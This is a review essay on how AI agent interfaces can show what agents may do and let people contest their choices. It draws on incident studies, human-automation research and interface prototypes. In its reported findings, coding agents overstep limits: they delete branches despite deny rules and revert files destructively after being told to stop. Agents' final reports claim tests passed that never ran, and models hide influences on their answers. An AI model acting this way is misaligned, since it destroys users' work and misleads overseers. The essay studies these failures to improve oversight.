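# Visible delegation boundaries and contestability in AI interfaces

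## What people hand over to an AI system, and why the limits are hard to see

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, files or an email account. People use agents to shop, book travel, write software and gather information. Delegation means that the system decides or acts for a person, either because the person told it to or because they left something open. Every request delegates in both ways, because nobody writes down everything a task involves. The delegation boundary is the line between what the system may decide or do alone and what stays with the person. Designers, lawyers and researchers have proposed many ways to make this boundary visible and to let people challenge what the system does within it, including editable plans, action records, permission rules and rights of review.

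### Buying museum tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of buying tickets to local museums to show what a person can still control once an agent is at work. The agent runs in a research interface described in *Magentic-UI* (2025). The user can edit the plan before it runs (co-planning), for instance to choose the museum's own website over a third-party seller. The user can also take over the browser (co-tasking) and must approve the payment (action guards). The agent may still pick the wrong day, or the museum may be closed on the day the user named.

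A parent might type, "Get us tickets for the science museum this weekend." This tells the agent which museum, roughly when, and to buy tickets rather than just look for them, but leaves the other decisions to the agent.

| Matter | What the parent wrote | What the agent did | Did it have to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "this weekend" | Picked Saturday | No |
| Ticket type | "us" | Two adults and a child, general admission, non-resident price | No |
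| Seller | Nothing | Used a reseller that charges a booking fee | No |
| Payment | Nothing | Selected the card saved in the browser | Yes, before paying |

Before the last step, the parent sees a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action before it runs. The prompt shows a total and a card number, and the parent clicks "allow". No money moved without consent, so the limit on the agent's authority held, but the family now has tickets for the wrong day from a seller the parent would have avoided.

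Delegation to an agent has two boundaries. The first is the limit on its authority, which sets the actions it may take alone. The second covers the choices it makes within that limit. Either can fail without the other. An agent that picks the right day, seller and ticket but pays without asking has overreached, meaning it acted outside the task the user gave it. The agent in the table did not overreach, and a stricter payment rule would not have helped the parent.

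A silent assumption is a choice the system makes to fill a gap in the request without telling the person. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an agent on an aquarium's prices, it guessed a youth price it could not find and assumed the family was from out of state. Some gaps appear only after the work has begun. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how safely agents plan long tasks, records a run in which a user asked for show tickets for a group of colleagues and told the agent to use the same card as last time. The agent counted four people in the group and put four seats in row C in the cart because that seemed "a good middle row". It noticed that the instruction did not specify which card only when it reached the saved payment methods. In a contrasting run, which the benchmark classes as safe, the agent asked for clarification before booking.

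An agent can ask questions before it acts, but it cannot settle every choice that way. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that grades what agents can do for their users, separates the ability to notice that "book a flight" is not yet a usable instruction from the ability to question the user about route, time, airline and ticket class until it is. Some choices, such as the seat row, appear only when the agent reaches the seller's page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also think that asking about every small choice would overburden people, even though small choices can matter. A useful agent will therefore still make some choices alone, and designers have to decide which of them to show, and when.

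### Why the boundary is hard to see

Most agents offer a trace, a record of the plan, reasoning and actions that the user can read during or after the work. A trace shows what the agent did, but it may not show what the agent was free to do or what would have stopped it. With a visible delegation boundary, the user can also see, while the agent is working, what the boundary covers, what enforces it, and what the agent decided within it.

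Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, used public complaints about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI to study how far ordinary practice falls short of this. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent's action, or a change in the state of its controls, departed from what the person expected. People had inferred the boundary from signals of very different strength. A deny rule runs in code, while a written instruction goes to a model that may or may not follow it, and past good behaviour guarantees nothing. When these signals appear in one session, people treat them as a single boundary, which Yan calls the perceived control contract.

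Yan sorts the failures by what the person had misjudged, if anything. In 3 of the 30 episodes, the person had understood a hard control correctly, but it failed. One developer had written rules against deleting code branches, and the tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch anyway, twice. In 17 episodes, the control worked as designed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, which was a documented feature, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, and not when it edited files through shell commands. In the remaining episodes, people either relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it or did not know that the agent could do a certain thing. One such instruction was "show me first", given before thousands of current notes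 disappeared.

These counts don't measure how often such failures occur. Yan worked alone, picked well-documented cases, and stopped before the categories had settled. The cases do show that a boundary can exist and be switched on while users still can't see the part of it that matters. The parent buying tickets could be confused in the same way. A request to "keep it under 80 dollars", a spending cap at the bank and the memory that the agent has always asked before paying feel like three layers of protection, but only the bank's cap is certain to constrain the agent. A standing rule is a permission that someone sets in advance for a whole class of actions (allow, ask or never). It works like the bank's cap if code enforces it, and like the request if it is only text that a model reads.

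### Users, decision subjects and the word "contestability"

Delegation has long been studied in organisations. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu defines it as one party, the principal, authorising another to act on its behalf, within a bounded scope and under supervision, while the consequences still matter to the principal. Principals delegate to gain expertise or save attention, but they give up some control. Mateescu holds that delegation to an AI system is legitimate only if people authorise it knowingly, and that using a product or accepting its general terms does not count. By that standard, much of what the museum agent did was never properly delegated. For example, the parent had not ruled out a reseller but had never authorised one.

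Mateescu also requires contestability, meaning that users can interrupt, revise and refuse what an agent does for them. More broadly, contestability is the ability to challenge a decision, or a step in it, with a real chance of changing it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, trace two uses of the term. In research on human-computer interaction, it often refers to expert users correcting a system they work with, while in law and policy it refers to challenges by decision subjects, the people a decision is about, who may never have used the system. Australia's proposed ethics framework for AI used the second sense when it called for an efficient process by which anyone affected by an algorithm can challenge its use or output. The two groups can overlap, as with a tool Lyons and colleagues discuss that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy, where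 the therapist is both the expert user and the person being evaluated.

They usually do not overlap. The parent has a stop button, a trace and a say over the plan, so rights of appeal against institutions add little. But suppose the museum runs an automated check on who qualifies for a discount, and it turns down a visitor. The visitor has no screen on which to edit anything, so better agent interfaces do not help. Whether the visitor can challenge the decision depends on whether the museum tells them it was made, gives reasons and has someone look again.

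Explanation and recourse are easily mistaken for contestability. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a result. It can help someone who wants to object, but it gives them no way to submit the objection. Recourse, in the technical literature that Lyons and colleagues review, is advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision. For example, a refused borrower might learn that paying off one credit card would reverse the decision. Such advice treats the refusal as correct. If the lender's file listed the wrong income, the borrower needs the file corrected and has no reason to change anything about themselves. Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as wider than explanation or recourse because it also requires a way for people to contest a decision if they choose, and a process for reviewing it.

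### Older work on automation

Engineers met most of these problems well before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people remotely control underwater vehicles that do part of the work themselves. Their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard way to describe how work is divided between people and machines. At level one the human does everything. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto it. From level seven to level nine the computer acts alone and differs only in when it informs the human afterwards, which is always at level seven, on request at level eight, and when its own rules call for it at level nine. At level ten the human has no role. The scale therefore included visibility from early on, though as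 reporting after the computer had acted.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the museum case, payment is at level five because the agent waits for approval, while the choice of Saturday is nearer level eight because the parent finds out about it by looking. A product that "asks before acting" may wait for approval at the final stage but be almost fully automatic at the other three.

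Evidence on what people lose track of when they supervise automation comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. They had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. During the mission, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots who got it wrong could describe the settings accurately afterwards, so they had the knowledge but could not apply it in time. This was one small simulator study, but its participants were trained professionals whose instruments showed the active mode, whereas few people who use a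 shopping agent have had any training in it.

Sarter and Woods suggest, among other remedies, a "history" display that shows visually what the automation has done and will do next. Today's agent traces resemble the part of that display that shows past actions.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. An agent that works through a vague request in a background tab can easily meet all three conditions. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and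 not from the displays, although the displays contained the relevant data. They therefore distinguish available data from observable data, which are displayed in a way that helps people notice things they were not looking for. Adding more output does not solve the problem, because a signal for every routine action is also distracting. Woods and Sarter also point out that users gain little from seeing what is wrong with the machine's solution if they can only take over the whole job by hand, which is much of the argument for contestability in addition to visibility.

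*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents excerpts from two public debates in 1997 about whether people should delegate to software at all. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees the result at once. He argued that users who understand the display and can predict the system will take responsibility for what they do with it, and that talk of intelligent agents undermines that. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that computing had become too large and changeable for anyone to handle item by item, and that overloaded people delegate. She added that even a perfect interface for repairing a car engine would not make her want to repair one.

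Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand what an agent does and what its limits are, and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said her slide could have been his own. One of Maes's examples shows how much users then had to specify. To sell a second-hand CD through an agent in the Kasbah marketplace, the owner told it to open at 12 dollars, go no lower than 9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end. These instructions set out the agent's whole mandate. A present-day agent accepts one loose sentence and fills in the rest, which is far more convenient but means that users no longer have to think about limits when they give instructions.

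### Where the proposals part

Four positions on what to do about this now compete:

- Interfaces should show, while the agent works, what it may do and what it has chosen in the person's place, because people cannot correct a choice they never saw.
- Outputs should come in parts, such as single claims, steps or assumptions, so that a person can reject or change one of them and have the result follow.
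- Systems should ask less and rely on limits that people set in advance and software enforces, because attention is scarce and people soon approve frequent prompts without reading them.
- A challenge carries weight only if the person has evidence of what happened and an independent reviewer has the power to overturn the decision.

Their advocates disagree partly about values, but mostly about four disputed questions. The first is whether people catch mistakes and overreach when an interface shows them, or rely on the system too much and accept wrong output. The second is whether people still count as authors when an AI helped produce their work. Their feeling that the work is their own (psychological ownership) may not match the record of which parts came from them, the AI or a source (provenance). The third is whether people's judgement stays independent when the system's reasoning is on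 the screen beside it. The fourth is whether legal rights to challenge a decision lead to different decisions.

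## The case for showing what an agent may do and what it chose

The parent who approved the museum payment would probably have changed the day and the seller if both had appeared beside the card number. Advocates of visible boundaries start from cases like this. People stay responsible for what an agent does in their name, and they often know things the agent does not, such as which day the family is free. They can use that knowledge only if they see the choice while they can still change it. A stop button or a right to complain does little for someone who doesn't know there is anything to stop or complain about. The position applies both to the limit on what the agent may do and to the choices it makes within that limit.

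### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu turns this intuition into a test, under which delegation to an agent is legitimate only if it meets five conditions. Each condition comes with a typical failure and indicators that an auditor could look for.

| Condition | Example of an indicator | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Separate permissions that the user can revoke | Default settings or broad consent hand over authority without real user control |
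| Bounded scope | Spending limits, restrictions to certain sites | The agent's activity grows beyond what the user first understood |
| Intelligible oversight | Activity logs, audit trails | Chains of delegated steps become too opaque to follow |
| Contestability | Rollback, human review | Users can no longer challenge an action once it has run |
| Preservation of practical human capacities | Periodic reviews, active confirmations | Constant background delegation slowly reduces the user's involvement |

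For oversight to be intelligible, users must be able to work out what the agent did, under whose authority and for which goal. They do not need to understand the inside of the model. A list of clicks would show only what the agent did.

Mateescu applies the conditions to Microsoft's Copilot Actions, a feature that books restaurants and buys tickets in the background. The user starts each task, which counts in favour of authorisation, and the task and the connected services limit the scope. It is unclear whether people who rely on such a feature for years keep their ability to supervise it. Mateescu's evidence is a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. The survey did not cover delegation to agents, and the association does not establish that using AI tools weakened critical thinking. The suggested remedy is active confirmations, but people soon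 stop reading frequent prompts.

A more basic weakness is that the indicators establish only that a control exists, so an auditor could tick "domain restrictions" for a product whose restrictions do nothing.

### Six interface patterns and the argument for regulating them

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, looked at what designers had already built. They examined 22 publicly documented agent systems, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and several research prototypes, and grouped the interface elements into six patterns:

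- **Visible thoughts, plans and actions.** The user can follow the agent's steps live or afterwards, and in some systems can edit the plan before it runs. Too little detail defeats the purpose and too much overwhelms people.
- **Control transfer.** The user can pause the agent or take over. The hard part is deciding what happens to an action that is already half finished.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent works only under the user's direct supervision and collects less information. OpenAI's Operator, for example, stopped taking its regular screenshots.
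- **Custom rules.** The user decides when the agent must ask, and these rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions.
- **Editable memory.** The user can read, correct and delete what the agent has stored or inferred about them.
- **Visible sandboxes.** A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer. The interface shows that the agent is inside one and whether it is still intact.

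Feng and colleagues argue that governments should regulate these elements directly. Precedents include laws in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, and other laws that require accessible interfaces and privacy controls. Their argument depends on interface rules also changing the underlying system, because a company can't offer a working "edit memory" button without building a memory that people can edit. Feng and colleagues admit that most of the patterns already make products easier to use, which gives companies a reason to adopt them. They still want rules, because a developer could drop a pattern for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test. They would start with the patterns that companies have the least commercial incentive to adopt. For example, few products report the health of an agent's sandbox, though many show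 the agent's thoughts.

This is a good argument for providing controls, but a weaker one for ensuring that they work. An inspector can check an unsubscribe button by pressing it, but there is no settled way to measure the health of a sandbox. Feng and colleagues warn that a poor measure could reassure users about a sandbox that has failed, and that people in watch mode may stop paying attention. They propose that AI safety institutes and outside evaluators test whether each pattern behaves as it should. The 22 systems show which designs are feasible, but the analysis did not test whether any of them helps users.

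### Where boundaries failed in 30 incidents

Yan's study of coding agents gives the best account so far of how a control can exist and still leave people unprotected. It uses GitHub issues, the public reports that users file about a software project, which Yan selected in two passes. Yan first searched the reports on Claude Code and Codex, found 137 candidates, read 16 closely and kept 13. These gave 15 episodes because one thread held accounts from three people. In the second pass, Yan added Gemini CLI and widened the search to 1,161 candidates. A script ranked them by whether the text mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan then read the 90 highest-ranked uncoded reports and kept 15 more.

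To qualify, a report had to describe what the user wanted, what control they expected to have, and an action or a change in the agent's controls that had real consequences. It also had to show an apparent breach of the expected boundary or the failure of a control meant to stop or undo the damage.

Yan compared each person's perceived control contract, the boundary they were counting on, with what the software enforced and found four kinds of gap:

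- **Unclear enforcement (17 episodes).** The control worked, but its scope was invisible, as with the safety rules in a subfolder.
- **Soft instruction treated as hard (5).** The person relied on a written instruction as though software enforced it.
- **Unseen capability (5).** The person did not know that the agent could do a certain thing. One agent had access to the email address a developer used to sign in and put it into ten commits, the saved records of changes to the code.
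- **Broken hard control (3).** The person understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed.

The case in which an agent deleted a branch twice despite active deny rules belongs to the last group. The developer had written the rules into Gemini CLI's policy files and checked the tool's own policy listing to confirm that they were on. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the tool loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands, the typed instructions the agent was using. The developer recovered the branch from a remote copy, but any work that existed only on the local machine would have been lost. The developer had done everything that advocates of visible boundaries could ask. The listing showed that the rules had loaded, and the developer reasonably took this to mean that the tool would enforce them.

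Yan also recorded where each boundary failed, because that determines where a fix has to go. An authorised action passes through six stages.

| Stage | What belongs to it | What went wrong in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rules that the model reads | Safety rules in a subfolder did not load when the agent edited files through shell commands |
| Permission | Allow and deny rules, approvals | The agent ran a command that an active deny rule should have blocked |
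| Interface | What the screen or a tool tells the person and the agent | A tool's note gave a false account of who had changed some files and told the model to keep quiet about it |
| Executor | The command that actually runs | After a move failed, the agent deleted the source folders, and five project directories were lost |
| Saved state | Snapshots, schedules and stored settings | A stored snapshot brought back private variables that the user had filtered out |
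| Recovery | Resuming, checkpoints, history | A resumed task showed an old history as the current one |

All five failures at the recovery stage came from controls whose scope people could not see. Hard controls broke at only two stages, permission and saved state, where people have the most reason to think that code enforces the limits.

People usually found out late. In 16 episodes they noticed only after damage had occurred, in 5 after the action but before it had further effects, and in 9 while it was running. Nobody reported noticing before the action began, but the selection rule makes that almost inevitable, since a user who spots a problem in time usually has no breach to report. The figures on stopping are more informative. Users' attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8, and failed in 8. One person typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits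 nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, then reverted the files with a destructive command without checking for unsaved work.

The same lack of visibility can also block actions people want. In three episodes, software refused an action the user had clearly authorised. One product had a "full access" setting, but a hidden policy for each task overrode it, and the only explanation on screen was "blocked by policy".

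Yan draws three design requirements from these cases. First, an interface should show where a permission applies, including which component enforces it, which actions and period it covers, and what can switch it off. Second, it should show the result of stopping, so that people can tell completed actions from cancelled ones. Third, it should show which state a recovery restores. Before offering a "Continue" button, for example, it should show what the agent will replay, and it should treat restoring the conversation separately from restoring the files. Yan offers these as requirements to test, and no one has yet shown that an interface that meets them prevents such failures.

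These counts can't be turned into failure rates, because public complaints don't show how many sessions had no problems. Of the reports the script marked as promising, 510 went unread. Yan kept no record of why the first 16 were chosen. The 30 episodes come from 24 distinct technical faults, so some faults are counted more than once. Even the ratio of 17 to 3 is fragile, because the evidence for one of the three broken controls (a schedule limited to 17 runs that started 116) is the user's own reading of the logs. The study does establish that each kind of failure happens, and that it happens to experienced developers, who can often read the source code and so have more information than shoppers and office workers.

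### Showing the choices made inside the limits

Yan's requirements would not have helped the parent, whose agent stayed within its authority. For the parent to catch the wrong day or the reseller, the interface has to show the choices the agent made along the way. Three recent prototypes try to do this, one after the run, one during it, and one when the agent has done nothing.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing people the routes an agent did not take. In its example, a teacher asks for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, which the request does not specify. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, and every step is correct, but the class arrives to find a surcharge. A trace could not easily have revealed the problem, because it shows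 the path taken and leaves the user to think of the others. A path map lists the points where the agent had a choice, the alternatives at each point, and the result that each combination would have produced. The agent finishes without interruption, and the user compares the outcomes before acting on one.

The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where reasonable methods can give opposite answers. Each of 48 people with some statistical training considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They stated their beliefs before and after looking at what they took to be AI-generated analyses. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

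The main measure was weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of zero means the person ignored the result, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 has a weight of 0.6. People who saw several paths gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Their final beliefs also tended to be closer to the middle of the available results. They spent over two minutes longer on the display and found it harder work. Showing nine paths had no clear advantage over showing three.

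When the researchers asked what people would try next, only 6 of the 48 named a specific alternative method or variable, and 10 more said vaguely that they would change something. This supports the case for visibility more directly than the main result does, because it suggests that people rarely come up with alternatives themselves. The main result depends partly on the study's design, because the single analysis was always an outlier. The study therefore measures how far alternatives protect people from an unusual answer, and the benefit would probably shrink if the agent's answer were typical. Human experts had also prepared the alternatives in advance, whereas an agent would have to find them itself, using extra computation, on a website it had never seen.

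Sidecar, a chat panel in the same browser tab as the agent, shows the agent's choices while it is still working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Most said they often watched the agent for mistakes, but they found its trace hard to follow, and those who left for another task lost their concentration. In Sidecar, a second model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning, and the code or video frames as they appear, and produces short "decision" cards. Each names a choice that the user's prompt left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs, and links to the evidence behind it. Other cards suggest directions to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work unless the user sends an instruction.

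Sixteen employees of a large technology company then built small web tools or made short videos, once with Sidecar and once without. They spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for involvement in what the AI was doing rose from 3.5 to 5. Six people discovered unwanted decisions during the run. One realised what sort of game the agent was building early enough to redirect it. Without Sidecar, the same person understood the agent's plan only when the finished interface appeared.

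The median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. Some of the extra effort was useful thought about the task, but some went into working out how a card related to the agent's work. A designer without a coding background received cards about an algorithm. She had deliberately left that layer to the agent and wanted to know where the spacing and the font had come from. Showing every silent assumption would therefore be a poor design, since people hand over some choices because they don't care about them. Pu and colleagues relied on ratings, activity logs and interviews from one-hour sessions, so the study doesn't show whether the finished tools and videos were any better.

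An agent can also decide to do nothing, which an ordinary trace does not record. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents SpotMe, an assistant that watches the screen, listens to speech and follows the mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds it evaluates the last 30 seconds and chooses to stay silent, ask whether help is welcome, or help directly. A panel called the Audit lists its interventions and a selection of the moments when it held back. Each entry shows what the system detected, how it interpreted the situation, and why it did or did not act. Separate settings control what SpotMe may perceive, how far it may step in, and which kinds of help it may give. Code enforces the main limits, so if a user switches off the microphone channel, for instance, speech never reaches the model.

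The researchers developed the design from sessions with 14 people in which a hidden human played the assistant. They then had 16 others use SpotMe to explore public data on fatal police use of force. Before opening the Audit, some participants thought SpotMe's silence was lag or that it was waiting for a question. Afterwards they described the silence as a decision, and all 16 agreed that seeing these entries helped them understand the system. Five disagreed with a particular decision or part of its justification. One participant responded to an entry with "Don't stay silent next time", but SpotMe couldn't act on such comments, and people could change its later behaviour only through the general settings. Nine participants left all the sensors on, but four of them barred SpotMe from helping unasked. A single "how proactive" slider would have forced those four to give up one preference for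 the other.

Participants made these choices at the end of one 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, and people may be less relaxed about sensors on their own computers. In the Audit, five participants could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it used that information to reach a conclusion about them. One asked how it could know that she was confused.

### Whether the displayed reasoning drove the action

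That participant's question points to the main objection to this position. Much of what agents display is text that a language model has written about its own work, and such text can be fluent and plausible but wrong about what led to the action. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. Feng and colleagues accept that the benefits of visible thoughts depend on faithfulness. If the reasoning is unfaithful, a visible boundary may be worse than a hidden one, because people will supervise the agent based on a false account of why it acted.

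A common test adds a hint to the prompt that pushes the model towards a certain answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early work in which models changed their answers because an authority figure supposedly favoured one, and left this out of their explanations. Newer models still do this to very different degrees. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models disclosed a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and that training method predicted it better than model size.

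A reasoning trace can leave out what a user would want to know. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models had to stay faithful to a source document but overrode it. GPT-4o typically did not mention the override in its reasoning, which discussed how the document was organised. Claude Sonnet more often argued that the source was misinformation, which read like responsible thinking but replaced the assigned task with another. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in about 81% of cases. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but even a careful reader of the trace would miss an unstated assumption like GPT-4o's.

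Other experiments, however, suggest that what an agent writes does guide what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two small open models had to move files, one of which was locked. When they wrote their own reasoning, they never moved the locked file. The researchers then swapped in reasoning written for a version of the task in which that file was unlocked, and one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. Changing the reasoning changed what the agents did, so it clearly had some control over their actions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) likewise found that agents carry out the decisions they state. It traced the fault to the step before, where agents draw the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. It also found that the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions could vary tenfold with the method used to extract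 the stated decision, which is a reason not to compare percentages across studies.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a review of the field, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent tracking which files are locked needs its notes, but picking Saturday over Sunday takes hardly any reasoning. The written reasons are therefore probably least reliable for the small choices that users most want to see. The same may be true of decisions to keep quiet. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that when models decide whether to speak, the content of their reasoning has a real but modest influence. Khan and colleagues are careful to describe SpotMe's Audit as an account written for users, not a trace of the model's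 hidden reasoning.

Defenders of visibility reply that interfaces should show recorded events and treat the agent's own account as a claim to check. The software around an agent logs every tool call, meaning each file it opens or command it runs, and the model does not write that log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some of this is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Reports matched the work when the agent had followed its plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work.

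Some claims had no supporting action in the log. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, but the log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They had drawn the 99 from claims that simple matching left unresolved, so the share for all claims may be much lower. They recommend showing the plan, the log and the report side by side, and marking any claim of success that no logged action checked.

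This reply answers most of the objection, but records can also mislead. In the deny-rule case, the software's policy listing accurately showed what had loaded but was useless for predicting what would happen. In the resumed-task case, the screen showed an old history although the later work was safe on disk. Yan therefore asks for a visible record that a check ran at the moment of the action, which is stronger evidence than a list of settings.

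A log also contains only what happened. For the museum tickets, it would include a click on Saturday and the reseller's web address, but not that Sunday was free or that the museum sold the same tickets without a fee. Something has to compare the log with the request and with the options the agent passed over, and in practice that is another language model, as in Sidecar. That model can be wrong too, so its links to the evidence matter. The parent can check a card in a few seconds if it says "bought from a reseller" and opens the checkout page, but not if it cites only the agent's reasoning. Path maps depend least on whether the agent reports its reasons accurately, because a family can compare two dates and two prices without knowing why the agent chose one.

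## The case for outputs that can be challenged part by part

A parent who can see that the agent chose a reseller still needs a way to change the seller. Rejecting the whole purchase means starting again, and on the second attempt the agent may correct the seller but get the date wrong. Some designers conclude that seeing a decision gives people no power over it, so they want output in parts that a person can reject or rewrite one at a time, with the rest of the result changing to match.

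The person often knows something the agent doesn't, which is also part of the case for visibility. They should not have to redo the whole task to use that knowledge, a point Woods and Sarter also made about cockpits.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) defines transparency as meaningful only if someone can actually produce it, it connects to the lives of the people affected, and it gives them some way to act. The paper draws on older research about governments, which found that an office can publish all its documents without giving the public any information they can use. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan makes a similar argument about professionals, saying that doctors who can contest a decision-support tool's advice will stay more actively engaged with it than current laws and professional standards encourage them to be.

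### Contestability by design

Contestability started as a design principle for expert tools. Hirsch and colleagues (2017) proposed it while designing software that assesses psychotherapists, and defined it as "humans challenging machine predictions", as Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) recount in *Contestable Camera Cars*. Hirsch's team reasoned that every model makes some mistakes, so a person should be able to step in before a prediction takes effect.

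Almada (2019) extended this to the people whom decisions are about, and to an earlier stage. People should be able to ask for human intervention after a decision, and also to dispute the data and modelling choices while developers are still building the system. Almada called this contestability by design.

Alfrink and colleagues brought these strands together in a framework based on a review of the literature. It has five system features.

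| Feature | Who mainly uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Developers, who set them up | A second, independent system checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | Operators, and sometimes decision subjects | Someone overrides a result or adds context that the system lacked |
| Explanations of system behaviour | Decision subjects | An account of how the system reached a decision and why its operator thinks the decision is justified |
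| Requests for human review and intervention | Decision subjects and people acting for them | A discussion with someone who has the authority to change the decision |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside bodies | Records of how developers built the system and how well it performs |

The framework adds six development practices, from policy limits set before any code is written to third-party oversight. Interactive control matters most to someone using an agent, because it is the only feature that lets them change part of the result themselves.

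Most of the literature behind the framework was theoretical, so Alfrink and colleagues applied the framework to a concrete case in a two-minute video about imaginary camera cars that look for rubbish on city streets. Residents in the video read an explanation, contact the city, discuss their concern with an official and agree on a change. After one complaint, the city has a person check the images before it sends a collection crew.

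The researchers then interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. Several raised a problem they called reporting inequality. Residents of wealthy neighbourhoods already report stray rubbish more often and get better service, and the city's real trials of rubbish detection were partly meant to correct that. If each complaint changed the system, the most articulate residents would regain their advantage. Other officials said a change prompted by one complaint could still be right if it helped most people. Nobody had built such a car, so the officials were describing what they expected to happen, but the worry applies to any system that improves only for those who object.

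Technical progress has been slow. Walsh, Leihn and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, wrote that regulators were demanding contestability even though explainable AI had no formal definition of it and no algorithm that guaranteed it. They proposed a definition and mechanisms that developers can build in from the start or add after a decision. Other researchers have built prototypes that accept objections to individual steps and have tested them with users.

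### Editing the steps behind a piece of music

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?*, compared letting people only read an AI's reasoning with letting them change it too. They chose music, where a system's reading of a word like "gentle" cannot be shown to be the correct one. They recruited 180 musicians: 60 with up to a year of composing experience, 60 with one to ten years, and 60 with more than ten. Each musician used three versions of an AI composing tool for two weeks each, in varying order, with a week's break between versions. All three ran on the same older model, GPT-4o.

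- **Hidden reasoning.** People typed a prompt and received music. If they disliked it, they could only rephrase the prompt.
- **Visible reasoning.** People could read the steps by which the system had interpreted their request, but they couldn't change them.
- **Editable reasoning.** In this version, called Mutelier (from "Music Atelier"), people could delete, add or annotate steps. It also warned them when a piece was sliding back towards common defaults such as C major, and offered branches that kept the unusual features.

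The musicians used each version to write an accompaniment, continue an excerpt, compose a piece from a text description and work on a project of their own. They then rated 15 statements on a seven-point scale, with five statements each on contestability, agency and plurality (whether the tool protected unconventional ideas). Six musicians, two from each experience group, also gave interviews.

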